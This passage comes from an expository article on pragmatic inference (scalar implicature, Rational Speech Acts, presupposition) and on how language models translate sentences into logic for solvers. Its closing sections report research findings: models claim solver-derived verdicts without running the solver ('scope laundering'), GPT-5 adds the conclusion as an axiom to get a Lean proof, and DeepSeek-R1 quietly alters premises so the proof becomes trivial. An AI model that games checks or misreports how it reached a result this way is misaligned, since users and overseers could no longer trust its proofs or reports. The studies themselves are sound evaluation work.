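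The same idea can explain the reply about the garage if the driver looks for a proof that it was helpful:

```
helpful :- garage_near, open, has_petrol.
```

The reply supplies `garage_near`. If assuming `open` and `has_petrol` costs 1 each, this explanation costs 2. Another explanation is that the passer-by was changing the subject, which might cost 5 because people seldom do that to a stranded driver. The driver therefore accepts the first. If he later sees a "closed" sign, he can no longer assume the garage is open and needs another explanation, such as that the passer-by didn't know it was closed.

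A proof checker can verify that `helpful` follows from the assumptions, and a program can add up the costs, but neither can check whether 1 and 5 were the right costs. A program also can't choose an explanation that its rules don't allow for. Grice also imagines someone reporting on a friend who works in a bank: "He likes his colleagues, and he hasn't been to prison yet." This might suggest that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous, and Grice accepts that the list of possible explanations may be endless. He thinks that what the speaker conveys in such cases is itself indeterminate.

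### Belief in degrees

People reliably infer "not all" from "some", but according to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026), they infer "The coffee is not hot" from "The coffee is warm" much less consistently. A default rule either applies or doesn't, so it can't express this difference. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, calculates a degree of belief instead. It represents a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a listener who takes words literally.

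Suppose there are two equally likely states, "some but not all passed" and "all passed", and the teacher can say either "some" or "all". The calculation has three steps.

1. **The literal listener.** "Some" is true in both states, so a listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only if all passed, so it gives that state a probability of 1.
2. **The speaker.** She chooses each word in proportion to the literal listener's belief in the true state, raised to a power called her rationality, which is 1 here. If not all passed, "all" would be false, so she always says "some". If all passed, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" with probability 1/3.
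3. **The pragmatic listener.** He hears "some" and applies Bayes' rule:

P(not all | "some") = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

His belief that not all passed has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumptions | Belief in "not all" before | After hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rationality of 4 instead of 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Both listeners expect, with probability 0.9, that all passed | 0.10 | 0.19 |
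| The speaker could also say "some but not all" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, hearing "some" nearly doubles the listener's belief in "not all", but he still thinks everyone probably passed. The model can therefore account for both the remark and what the listener already expected, which the default rule could not do.

The implicature disappears in the last row. A speaker who wanted to convey "not all" would now usually say so outright, so "some" is equally likely in both states. Exhaustification has the same problem. If both "all" and "some but not all" are alternatives to "some", we can deny either but not both, so neither is innocently excludable. A penalty for longer phrases helps in the Rational Speech Acts model, though someone has to choose its size. If the extra words halve the weight of "some but not all", the listener's belief in "not all" rises to 0.6.

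The model could also fit "warm" and "hot", with a different rationality parameter or different starting beliefs. But if researchers fit those values to listeners' answers, the model reproduces the difference between the two pairs of words without explaining it.

### Does Theo have a wife?

"Theo's wife hates sonnets" presupposes that Theo has a wife. So does "Theo's wife doesn't hate sonnets", although negating a sentence normally removes its entailments. A presupposition often remains when the sentence is part of a longer one, too, and theorists have tried to state rules for when it does.

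According to satisfaction theories, a listener interprets "If A, then B" by temporarily adding A to what he already accepts and then interpreting B. If B presupposes p, then p only has to hold once A is added, so the whole sentence presupposes "if A, then p". This works well for "If Theo is married, his wife hates sonnets". The predicted presupposition is that if Theo is married, he has a wife. This is trivial, and the sentence indeed leaves open whether he is married.

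It works badly for "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", from Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*. The theory predicts the lower of these two lines, while people infer the upper one:

```
has_wife(theo).
has_wife(theo) :- hates(theo, sonnets).
```

Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem, after a 1996 paper by Bart Geurts. The mismatch can reverse a program's answer. If a Prolog program contains only the lower line and nothing about what Theo hates, the query `has_wife(theo)` fails, and the system reports that he has no wife.

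One response is that people do start from the conditional presupposition but often strengthen it. Listeners usually accept a presupposition that is new to them, which linguists call accommodation. There is no obvious reason why a man's hating sonnets would mean he has a wife, so it is simpler to accept that Theo has one. In "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", listeners don't need to strengthen the conditional, because divers tend to own wetsuits.

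*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states this idea in terms of probability. The listener compares Pr(p | c), the probability of p given the background c, with Pr(p | A, c), its probability if A is also true. If A makes p much more likely, he tends to accept only "if A, then p". Otherwise, he accepts p itself.

A program can make the comparison once it has the two probabilities and a definition of "much". Researchers can estimate the probabilities by surveying people. Azin and colleagues asked 30 English speakers to rate, for example, how likely someone at a gym is to be a musician and have a guitar, or to speak French and have a guitar. Statements designed to be unlikely, middling and likely got average ratings of 2.8, 4.4 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale. These ratings are only a rough guide to the comparison, because participants were rating the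 probability of A and p together, which is lower than Pr(p | A, c) whenever A is uncertain.

Even the judgements a theory should predict are unsettled. In the diver example, the earlier paper's human-based label is that John has a wetsuit, with no "if", while the later paper treats both readings as possible. Azin and colleagues report that linguists still have no consensus on the problem after decades of work.

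### Who supplies the inputs?

Each of these methods is exact enough for a computer to run, and each needs inputs that the sentence doesn't contain.

| Method | What somebody must supply | What the rules then calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Pairs such as "some" and "all", and the contexts in which they matter | Whether "not all" survives later remarks |
| Exhaustification | The alternatives | Which alternatives to deny |
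| Abduction | The possible assumptions and their costs | The cheapest explanation |
| Rational Speech Acts | The possible states and phrases, their starting probabilities and costs, and the speaker's rationality | How strongly to believe each state |
| Presupposition by probability | How likely the presupposition is with and without the condition, and a threshold | Whether to accept it outright |

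Researchers disagree about whether rules could also supply the inputs. Those who think so can start with the question under discussion, which often determines what is relevant. If the question is "Who passed?", the relevant facts are whether Ann passed, whether Ben passed, and so on for each student. Explicit questions are common, at least in linguists' examples. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* notes that in Julia Hirschberg's collection of 185 naturally occurring implicatures, 180 arose from answers to questions. Van Rooij and Schulz have also proposed including the participants' beliefs and preferences in the calculation, so that the same question could call for a full list in one context and a single example in another. Rules of this kind could handle many of the conversations at a shop's returns desk, because customers there ask a limited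 range of questions.

The argument against writing pragmatic inference as rules is that relevance and brevity leave far too many alternatives to what the speaker said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out that someone who says "Some athletes smoke" could have said, almost as briefly, that at least 1% of athletes smoke, or that some athletes smoke filterless Marlboros. Both are more informative, yet nobody takes the speaker to be denying them. The entry also gives cases where the obvious alternative is the wrong one. If someone asks whether the Ethiopians won any gold medals and hears "They won some silver medals", the implicature is that they won no gold, not that they won some but not all of the silvers. "John met a woman" suggests that she was not his wife, but "John broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own.

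The speaker's intentions are also hard to capture in rules. A man who says "I ate some of the cookies" may mean that he left some, that he didn't keep count, or, as a joke, that he ate them all. All three could be cooperative, so assuming that he is cooperating isn't enough to determine which he means. A suspect under cross-examination can also answer "Were you at the party?" with "I had to work" to imply that she wasn't there, even though nobody in court expects her to cooperate.

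Grice found questions about what is relevant, and how this shifts during a conversation, "exceedingly difficult", and he left them for later work. Van Rooij and Schulz are more optimistic about formalization, but they still describe defining the relevant information as "not at all trivial". In their model, if every statement about what the speaker knows or doesn't know counts as relevant, no state of knowledge contains less than any other, so the calculation has nothing to minimize.

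The counterexamples convincingly show that Grice's maxims alone don't determine what a speaker implies. A richer theory might still do so, and the counterexamples are weaker where an institution fixes the questions and purpose of the conversation in advance. For open conversation, no existing theory generates the right alternatives in general. A hybrid system that handles the medals example correctly therefore needs a person or a language model to judge that the alternative to "some silver medals" is "gold", not "every silver medal".

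## How do language models read words such as 'some' and 'or'?

An engineer reports, "Some of the tests failed." A hybrid system could give its solver either of these formulas:

- ∃x (test(x) ∧ failed(x))
- ∃x (test(x) ∧ failed(x)) ∧ ∃y (test(y) ∧ ¬failed(y))

The upper formula contains only what the sentence entails. The lower one adds the implicature that not all the tests failed. If asked whether every test failed, the solver can return "no" from the lower formula but only "unknown" from the upper one. Its answer therefore depends on how the language model that writes the formula reads "some".

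### One model with more or less thinking

Users can often limit or turn off the reasoning, or "thinking", that a model does before it answers. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this to test how thinking affects interpretation. They varied only the amount of thinking and left each model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. They tested 40 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and seven closed ones.

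In a typical question, a speaker says that some teenagers criticize Guy, and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all of them do. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" the literal one. With full thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four became more pragmatic, five showed no significant change, and one changed only in the yes-or-no format.

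The table shows how much the share of pragmatic answers changes, in percentage points, from the least thinking to the most. An asterisk marks changes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7* | −22.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | +4.4* |
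| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* |

Qwen3-32B's share of pragmatic answers for "some" fell from about 65% to about 15%. The open models' figures come from only 26 to 33 items per word, but Kou and colleagues repeated the test on many of these models with 300 items per word. In the larger test, Qwen3-32B's drops were slightly larger, and Qwen3.8-27B's drop for "some" became statistically clear.

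Some models answered fairly literally even with thinking off. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave the pragmatic answer for "some" only 39% of the time. It also accepted sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" as good descriptions of the facts 97% of the time. Most adults in earlier experiments rejected such sentences.

Most models also made little use of what the speaker knew. As the teacher example showed, "some" suggests "not all" only if the speaker has seen all the results. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of annotators judged "some" misleading in every scenario they reviewed where the speaker had checked everything, and acceptable in all the others they reviewed. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4 points between the two kinds. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose answers differed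 by 84 points at low effort and 63 at high effort.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Kou and colleagues looked for where a model's reading changes by cutting off its written reasoning after a set number of tokens and making it answer from there. They repeated this with progressively later cutoffs in the same reasoning.

Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer for "some" 36% of the time without reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning, and 1% by the end of its reasoning. The pattern for "or" was similar. Qwen3-32B showed no early rise, but most of its fall also came after the first 128 tokens. The paper's title describes this pattern, in which a model "entertains" the pragmatic reading and later "cancels" it.

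For "some", 67% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces gave a pragmatic answer at some point when cut off early and a literal one at the end. This probably overstates how many traces really shifted from a pragmatic to a literal reading, because each was cut at up to eight points and one pragmatic answer at any of them was enough to count. The averages don't have this problem, and they also move from pragmatic to literal.

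The test also doesn't show what a model would have concluded without the interruption. Kou and colleagues expected words such as "technically" to mark the switch to the literal reading, but such words came before the switch in only 21% of the pieces of reasoning that switched.

Kou and colleagues think the results fit Levinson's proposal that listeners infer "not all" from "some" by default and withdraw the inference when there is evidence against it. The order of the results fits, but Qwen3-8B's starting point of 36% is low for a default.

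They also tried using the early reading as a remedy, taking Qwen3-8B's answer after 128 tokens for questions about what the speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes. On new items that called for the pragmatic reading, accuracy rose from 1% to only 21%. They did not apply the method to items that called for a literal reading, so accuracy on those could not have fallen.

### Models that became less literal

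Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more pragmatic answers with thinking on, but much of the increase came from a greater tendency to answer "yes". Its rate of "yes" answers also rose when Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence, leaving nothing to interpret. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking made its answers more literal.

The result also reversed when the model had to choose whether "not all" must be true, may be true or must be false. With these three options, thinking reduced Sonnet's pragmatic answers by about 10 points. However, the model was asked what follows if the first sentence is true, so the literal answer is correct. A model could reasonably become more pragmatic about what a speaker believes and more literal about what must be true. Sonnet's answers to the reworded question make that explanation less likely in its case. The explanation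 fits Claude Opus 4.8 better, since that model became slightly more pragmatic under both wordings of the yes-or-no question and hardly changed with three options.

The same point weakens one piece of evidence for the main result. Of 24 open models that took the three-option test, 21 became more literal about "some" or "or". A mere preference for the word "no" can't explain this shift, but the shift doesn't show that thinking makes models misunderstand speakers, because the literal answer was correct in that format.

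Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 also became more pragmatic about "some". Kou and colleagues tested them only with yes-or-no questions, so a shift towards "yes" could also explain part of their increase. GPT-5's result is firmer because the model became more literal at high effort even though it answered "yes" more often when the prompt left out the speaker's sentence. That shift should have made it look more pragmatic.

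### Where thinking helps

Thinking did not make models more literal about everything. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 50% to 72% on presuppositions in constructed sentences, by 10 points on presuppositions in naturally occurring text, and by 17.5 points on a collection of indirect answers. In one example of an indirect answer, someone considering a job change is asked whether he wants a new challenge and replies that he has been bored at work, which the model has to interpret as "yes". Fourteen models took the indirect-answer test and the natural-text presupposition test, and none did significantly worse on either with thinking.

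A likely reason is that the literal content of an indirect answer doesn't settle the question. "I've been bored" means yes or no only once the reader connects boredom with wanting a change, and reasoning can supply that connection. "Some", by contrast, already has a literal reading that reasoning can support.

### When the speaker takes it back

A good reader also drops an implicature when the speaker withdraws it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers et al., 2026) introduces a test of this called ImplicatureX. Each of its 271 items has a remark, something the remark implies, and a follow-up that cancels or weakens the implication. In one item, from a recorded telephone conversation, a speaker says they live close to the golf course, which suggests they play there. The speaker then adds that the house is taking up their time.

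Linguists checked the items, and 90 people rated how likely each implied statement was, either with or without the follow-up. The models classified each implied statement as true or false. An item counted as a success if "true" was the model's more likely answer before the follow-up and became less likely after it. For people, the average rating had to be above the midpoint of their adjusted scale without the follow-up and lower with it.

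| | "Some" | News articles | Constructed dialogues | Telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 91% | 84% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 80% | 81% | 76% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 65% | 59% | 54% |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models fall short of people, especially in natural conversation. They are probably right, but the scores don't reliably show which model understands conversation best. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, did best on the telephone conversations partly because it tends to answer "true". It favored "true" for 92% of the statements implied in those conversations even when it saw neither the remark nor its context. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, accepted every "not all" statement even when they didn't see the sentence that contained "some".

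The test may also underrate the GPT models. For open models, the researchers could read exact probabilities, so even a tiny fall counted as an update. For GPT-5.4, they had to estimate the probability from ten answers per item. If the true probability fell from 99% to 95%, all ten answers would probably still be "true", and the test would record no update.

Kou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the same items. With full thinking, it recognized 65% of the "some" implicatures, down from 100% without thinking, but its score for cancellations rose from 46% to 94%. Both changes may have the same cause, because a model that rejects "not all" more often will also score higher when that implicature is cancelled.

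### From "good" to "not excellent"

People infer "not all" from "some" more reliably than "not hot" from "warm". Cho tested whether six language models show the same variation, using 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", and 100 sentences for each pair. The models were small versions of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, with at most 7 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than current models.

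Cho compared two methods. One measured whether the model gave "The movie is not excellent" a higher probability than "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The other asked the model outright which conclusion it could draw. Asking outright nearly always produced more pragmatic answers, and the two methods' results were generally only weakly correlated (about 0.10 to 0.25). Only some combinations of model and prompt produced results that varied gradually across word pairs, as people's do.

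Some Qwen2 models chose "not excellent" almost every time they had to pick between the two sentences. People don't draw the inference so uniformly, so this result is not a sign of good judgement. The prompts also list "not excellent" as option 1, so a model that picked option 1 regardless of its content would get the same score. When Kou and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about similar pairs, Qwen3-8B drew the inference only 5% of the time without thinking and 10% with thinking. The models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the format of the question matters a great deal.

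### A wife or a conditional wife?

Azin and colleagues built a test of the proviso problem, which the sentence about Theo and his wife illustrated, by expanding 900 pairs of sentences to about 8,500. For the original pairs, annotators had judged that the unconditional statement, such as "Theo has a wife", follows. The comparison with people therefore relies on annotators' labels, not on a new experiment.

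The tests used four small models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. On the original 900 pairs, RoBERTa and DeBERTa always matched the human labels and never the conditional reading that satisfaction theories predict. Llama matched the human labels on 74% to 86% of pairs, depending on the type of sentence, while Gemma did poorly. But all 900 pairs have the same human label, so a model that always answered "it follows" would also have scored 100%.

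This weakness appeared when sentences were altered. People conclude from "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" that Matt has a wetsuit. In one altered version, John's friend brings her wetsuit instead, so it no longer follows that Matt has one. Without further training, the models recognized this in only 24% to 52% of such cases. After training on similar material, all four models scored below 4% on altered sentences with "again". For example, given a sentence about Nadia never watching *Titanic* again, they still concluded that she had seen *Star Wars*.

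These models thus agreed with people's labels largely because they recognized a familiar sentence pattern. Larger models may do better, but stronger reasoning does not necessarily help. According to Kou and colleagues, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, the paper with the guitar survey, found that models with stronger reasoning gave less human-like judgements about such sentences. This limits how far the gains that thinking brought on presuppositions apply to sentences like the one about Theo.

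### What would reach the solver?

These studies tested models' answers, not their translations into logic, so any effect on hybrid systems is an inference. The inference is plausible because a model that reads "some" literally when answering a question may well do the same when writing a formula. A request for a formula could even encourage the literal reading. GPT-5 and the two Claude models seldom gave the pragmatic answer in the three-option format, which asked what must be true.

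Whether a literal translation is a fault depends on the task. On a logic benchmark, the correct answer to "Did every test fail?" is "unknown", and a translator that adds "not all" makes the solver derive something the premises don't entail. But the engineer's colleague wants to know what she meant, and "unknown" leaves out what she in effect told him, that not all the tests failed. If a teacher says "Ann or Ben passed" and the records show that Ann did, a literal reading leaves Ben's result open, while the enriched reading, "not both", implies that he failed. A contract may call for either reading, and the choice can be a legal question.

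Switching off thinking would be a crude remedy because it could make the translator worse at indirect answers, and some models read "some" literally even without thinking. An instruction may work better. Kou and colleagues started a model's reasoning with one sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. This raised Qwen3-32B's share of pragmatic answers for "some" from 15% to 30%, still less than half its share without thinking, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 1% to 45%, slightly above its share without thinking.

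To test hybrids directly, researchers could ask the same models to translate the same sentences into formulas, with thinking on and off, and have a solver check whether each formula entails "not all".

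## Does the formula say what the text says?

Asking a solver whether a formula entails "not all" tests only one consequence of a translation. A faithful translation is true exactly when the text is true, so all of its consequences must be right. Whether a translation is faithful depends on what the symbols mean and on any background axioms, such as that no cube is a tetrahedron. Brunello and colleagues find that most systems output the formula without stating either. One of their examples shows that faithfulness also depends on the choice of vocabulary.

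### One sentence, three formulas

For the sentence "Every student passed some exam", Brunello and colleagues give three formulas.

| Vocabulary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Exams | ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) |
| A single property | ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)) |
| Grades | ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g))) |

Suppose the text adds that Ann is a student and that logic was the only exam. A reader concludes that Ann passed logic, and a solver can derive the same from the formula with exams. The solver can derive only `PassedSomeExam(ann)` from the formula with a single property, because nothing connects that property to any particular exam. With the formula that includes grades, it can derive that Ann got a sufficient grade in logic. It can also use later sentences about grades, which the other two formulas cannot represent. But if the examiners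 in an oral exam pass or fail students without grading them, the English sentence can be true while the formula with grades is false.

A background axiom can make up for a coarse vocabulary:

∀x (PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

Given this axiom, the formula with a single property is equivalent to the one with exams. Without it, the formula is adequate only if nothing in the rest of the text depends on which exam a student passed. A translator who works one sentence at a time can't know whether anything does.

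The sentence also has a reading that none of the three formulas expresses, on which all the students passed the same exam:

∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

Two formulas for one sentence can differ because their vocabularies differ, because the sentence is ambiguous, or because one of them is wrong. Brunello and colleagues argue that researchers have mixed up the choice of vocabulary with translation, and that this helps explain why studies disagree about how well language models translate. They recommend giving the model the vocabulary and its meanings in advance, then testing whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. They report that the best reasoning models do well under those conditions. This method makes scores comparable but leaves the choice of vocabulary untested, and they found no study that evaluates that choice directly.

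Reference formulas can be wrong too. An audit by the same group found many ambiguous or incorrect formulas in FOLIO's validation set, even though experts had written them and a theorem prover had checked that they gave the expected answers.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

Writing reference formulas takes expertise, so most studies score only the final answer. Suppose a model mistranslates the sentence about exams to mean that all the students passed the same one. If the question is whether Ann passed an exam, the solver correctly returns "yes". The mistake shows only if the question is whether Ann and Ben passed the same exam, because the solver still returns "yes" when the right answer is "unknown".

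A wrong answer doesn't reliably show which formula is mistaken either. The error may be in any one of them, or the formulas may leave out background knowledge that a reader supplies.

The same weakness can get into training data. ProofFOL is a collection of about 10,000 translations that GPT-4o wrote for ProofWriter problems. It includes only translations for which a theorem prover reached the expected answer. This filter removes many bad translations but keeps any wrong ones that still lead to the right answer.

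"Unknown" is the easiest answer to get right by mistake, because unrelated formulas prove nothing about each other. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) tested whether Zephyr-7B, a small open model, could tell if the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The model wrote a formula for each sentence and then gave its own answer. Prover9 separately derived an answer from the same formulas, and a pair counted as neutral if Prover9 found no proof. Each cell gives the model's share of right answers, then Prover9's, which leaves out pairs that caused an error.

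| Topic of the sentences | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | 71% / 8% | 95% / 0% | 18% / 99% |
| Conditionals | 75% / 60% | 55% / 50% | 44% / 100% |
| Negation | 0% / 0% | 60% / 99% | 90% / 100% |
| Quantifiers | 72% / 60% | 83% / 27% | 29% / 100% |

A simple average over the three labels would put Prover9 ahead on every topic except comparatives, but mostly because of its scores on neutral pairs. Its 99% on neutral comparatives means little when it proved only 8% of the entailments and none of the contradictions. Noble and colleagues suspect that the two formulas in a pair often shared no predicates. For contradictions involving negation, however, the formulas were good enough for Prover9 to clearly beat the model.

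Asking the model for extra formulas about relevant world knowledge reversed the problem. On comparatives, Prover9 then got every entailment right and every other pair wrong, as one would expect if the extra formulas let it prove the second sentence even when that didn't follow from the first.

Writing formulas usually improved the model's own answers, even when the formulas were of little use to Prover9. Zephyr-7B recognized 4% of the contradictions with quantifiers when it answered directly and 83% when it wrote formulas first, but its accuracy on neutral pairs with quantifiers fell from 97% to 29%. Current models are much stronger, so these percentages are dated. But any study that counts failed proofs as "unknown" will credit bad translations in the same way. The long proofs discussed earlier showed a similar pattern with a much newer model.

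### Reading contracts strictly

Even people can be unsure what a real document entails. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage from a contract with a hypothesis about it, and the original labels reflect how a reader would ordinarily interpret the passage. They relabelled 400 items by a stricter test. A hypothesis is entailed only if it follows logically from the passage, contradicted only if the two cannot both be true, and otherwise neutral.

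Under this test, 71 items moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, 89 in all. Another 18 moved the other way, and two switched between entailment and contradiction. (The totals that the paper gives for the new labels add up to 500 instead of 400, without an explanation.)

In one neutral item, the contract limits the recipient to using the information for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The hypothesis follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

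Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether an item was entailed or neutral, and a logician decided those cases.

Some of the strict labels are debatable. For example, one passage covers all information disclosed in any way or form. The annotators labelled "Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information" as neutral because the inference relies on the assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing information. If an assumption like that rules out entailment, a text entails little beyond rewordings of itself.

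In an example from the annotation guidelines, "The company may disclose confidential information to affiliates" does not entail "The company may disclose confidential information". The second sentence does follow if it means "to somebody", but not if it means "to anybody", and an annotator has to choose between these translations before applying the strict test. The 89 changes therefore partly reflect how much ordinary readers assume, and partly how strictly these annotators chose to read.

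### Five models and a solver

For some of the neutral items, Wang and colleagues wrote new hypotheses that needed no extra assumption, which brought the set to 610. They then had five models classify the items in four ways. In the first and simplest, the model had only the annotation guidelines. In the second, it had the long instructions for formalizing a contract but answered directly. In the third, it translated the texts into formulas and gave its own verdict on them. In the fourth, Z3, a widely used solver, derived the verdict from the formulas.

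| Model | Guidelines, direct answer | Long instructions, direct answer | Formulas, model's verdict | Formulas, Z3's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. It raised accuracy for all five models compared with direct answers under the long instructions. Compared with the guidelines alone, it raised accuracy for three models and slightly lowered it for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

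Z3 scored below the model in every row, but part of the gap has nothing to do with logic. For most of the models, programs that still didn't run after three rounds of repair appear to have been counted as wrong. These made up 24% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, 16% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 6% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Without them, Z3's accuracy would be about 59%, 57% and 64%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such programs, and a breakdown of Z3's mistakes on its formulas adds up to only 12%, which doesn't fit the 74.5% accuracy in the table. If the breakdown is right, Z3 was more accurate than Claude's own verdicts.

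Wang and colleagues describe Z3 as conservative because it often returned "neutral" when the correct label was entailment. It did so on 5% of the items with Claude's formulas and 27% with Llama's. But the labels were already strict, so caution is a poor explanation for these results. If the labels are right, the contracts entail the hypotheses, and the translation into formulas lost whatever made the hypotheses follow.

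Translations also added content. One clause requires either party to return materials on request, but its formalization included axioms about permissions and about obligations that outlast the agreement, neither of which is in the clause. The models had been instructed to write out the assumptions behind a contract, so some additions were to be expected. But once these are in the program, Z3 treats them the same as the terms the parties signed.

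As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose starting with what Z3 can prove without such additions, then showing a lawyer the smallest set of assumptions that would change "neutral" to a definite answer. They have not tested this.

### A formal verdict without a formal derivation

In the third method, the model was prompted to classify each item by running the solver, but it answered without running anything. It often reported an entailment or a contradiction when Z3, run on the same formulas, found neither. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*: the model reasons informally and presents the conclusion as if a solver had derived it. The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

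These figures show that a model's report of a formal result is no substitute for the result. The model may have ignored the formulas and judged the contract directly, or reasoned from the formulas and made a mistake, but the figures don't show which. Some of the verdicts must have been right about the contract, since Z3 often returned "neutral" when the hypothesis did follow from the contract. Such a verdict counts as correct when accuracy is scored, but it misleads a reader who takes it as proof that the formulas entail the hypothesis.

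The opposite error was less common. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, Z3 found a correct entailment or contradiction that the model had missed in its own formulas.

A system that runs the solver and keeps its output, as PrologMCP does, avoids this form of scope laundering. However, the model still writes the formulas that go into the solver.

### Do models change the premises to get a proof?

When one model writes both the axioms and the proof, it can make a proof possible by changing the axioms. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did this when writing proofs for the proof assistant Lean. They used 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 multi-step problems from Multi-LogiEval. They counted an unfaithful formalization as gaming if it allowed a proof that a faithful one would not have, whatever the reason for the error.

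In the main tests, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in a single pass. In one version, it chose its answer freely. In another, it had to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in a separate run, but could report failure. If the premises are consistent, a faithful formalization allows at most one of these proofs. A further version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

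Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in these tests. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the output, and the models mostly reported failure when they had to prove the wrong answer. On FOLIO, each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the version. Most of these problems had contradictory premises or, in one case, a wrong label, and excluding them left at most four.

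They also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the formalizations behind 124 wrong answers, and it classified 95 as faithful. The hint seems to have had some effect, because the judge found 17 of the 49 formalizations with the hint unfaithful, compared with 12 of the 75 without it.

### Separating translation from proof

Kim and colleagues also tried a two-stage design, using the same model for both stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It then received this text and the original problem, and had to supply a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem.

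GPT-5 added axioms at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, while DeepSeek-R1 did so only once. Of the 105 additions by GPT-5 that the judge classified, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom, 17 stated common knowledge that the text left out, 13 had no basis, and 12 created a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A short program can detect all of these additions by comparing the two versions.

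The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof. The two-stage design may have encouraged them, since the model could not go back and correct the first stage. On FOLIO, 94% of GPT-5's "true" and "false" answers were right in a single pass, compared with 71% in two stages.

DeepSeek-R1's mistakes came at the first stage, where a comparison of the two versions finds nothing. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proper derivation needs the premise that Tokyo hosted those Games, and a rule that connects winning in a place with winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the statement about Tokyo as a statement about the last Olympics:

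```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal   : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

The model's visible reasoning had included the observation that this interpretation would make the theorem trivial. The answer "true" was correct, Lean accepted the proof, the second stage had changed nothing, and the judge did not detect the problem. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, found no proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It reported "uncertain" because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate.

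The judge missed another error in a single-pass run, where a question about a design *by* Max became a formula about a design that Max *adores*. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ended in "uncertain", but its final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false".

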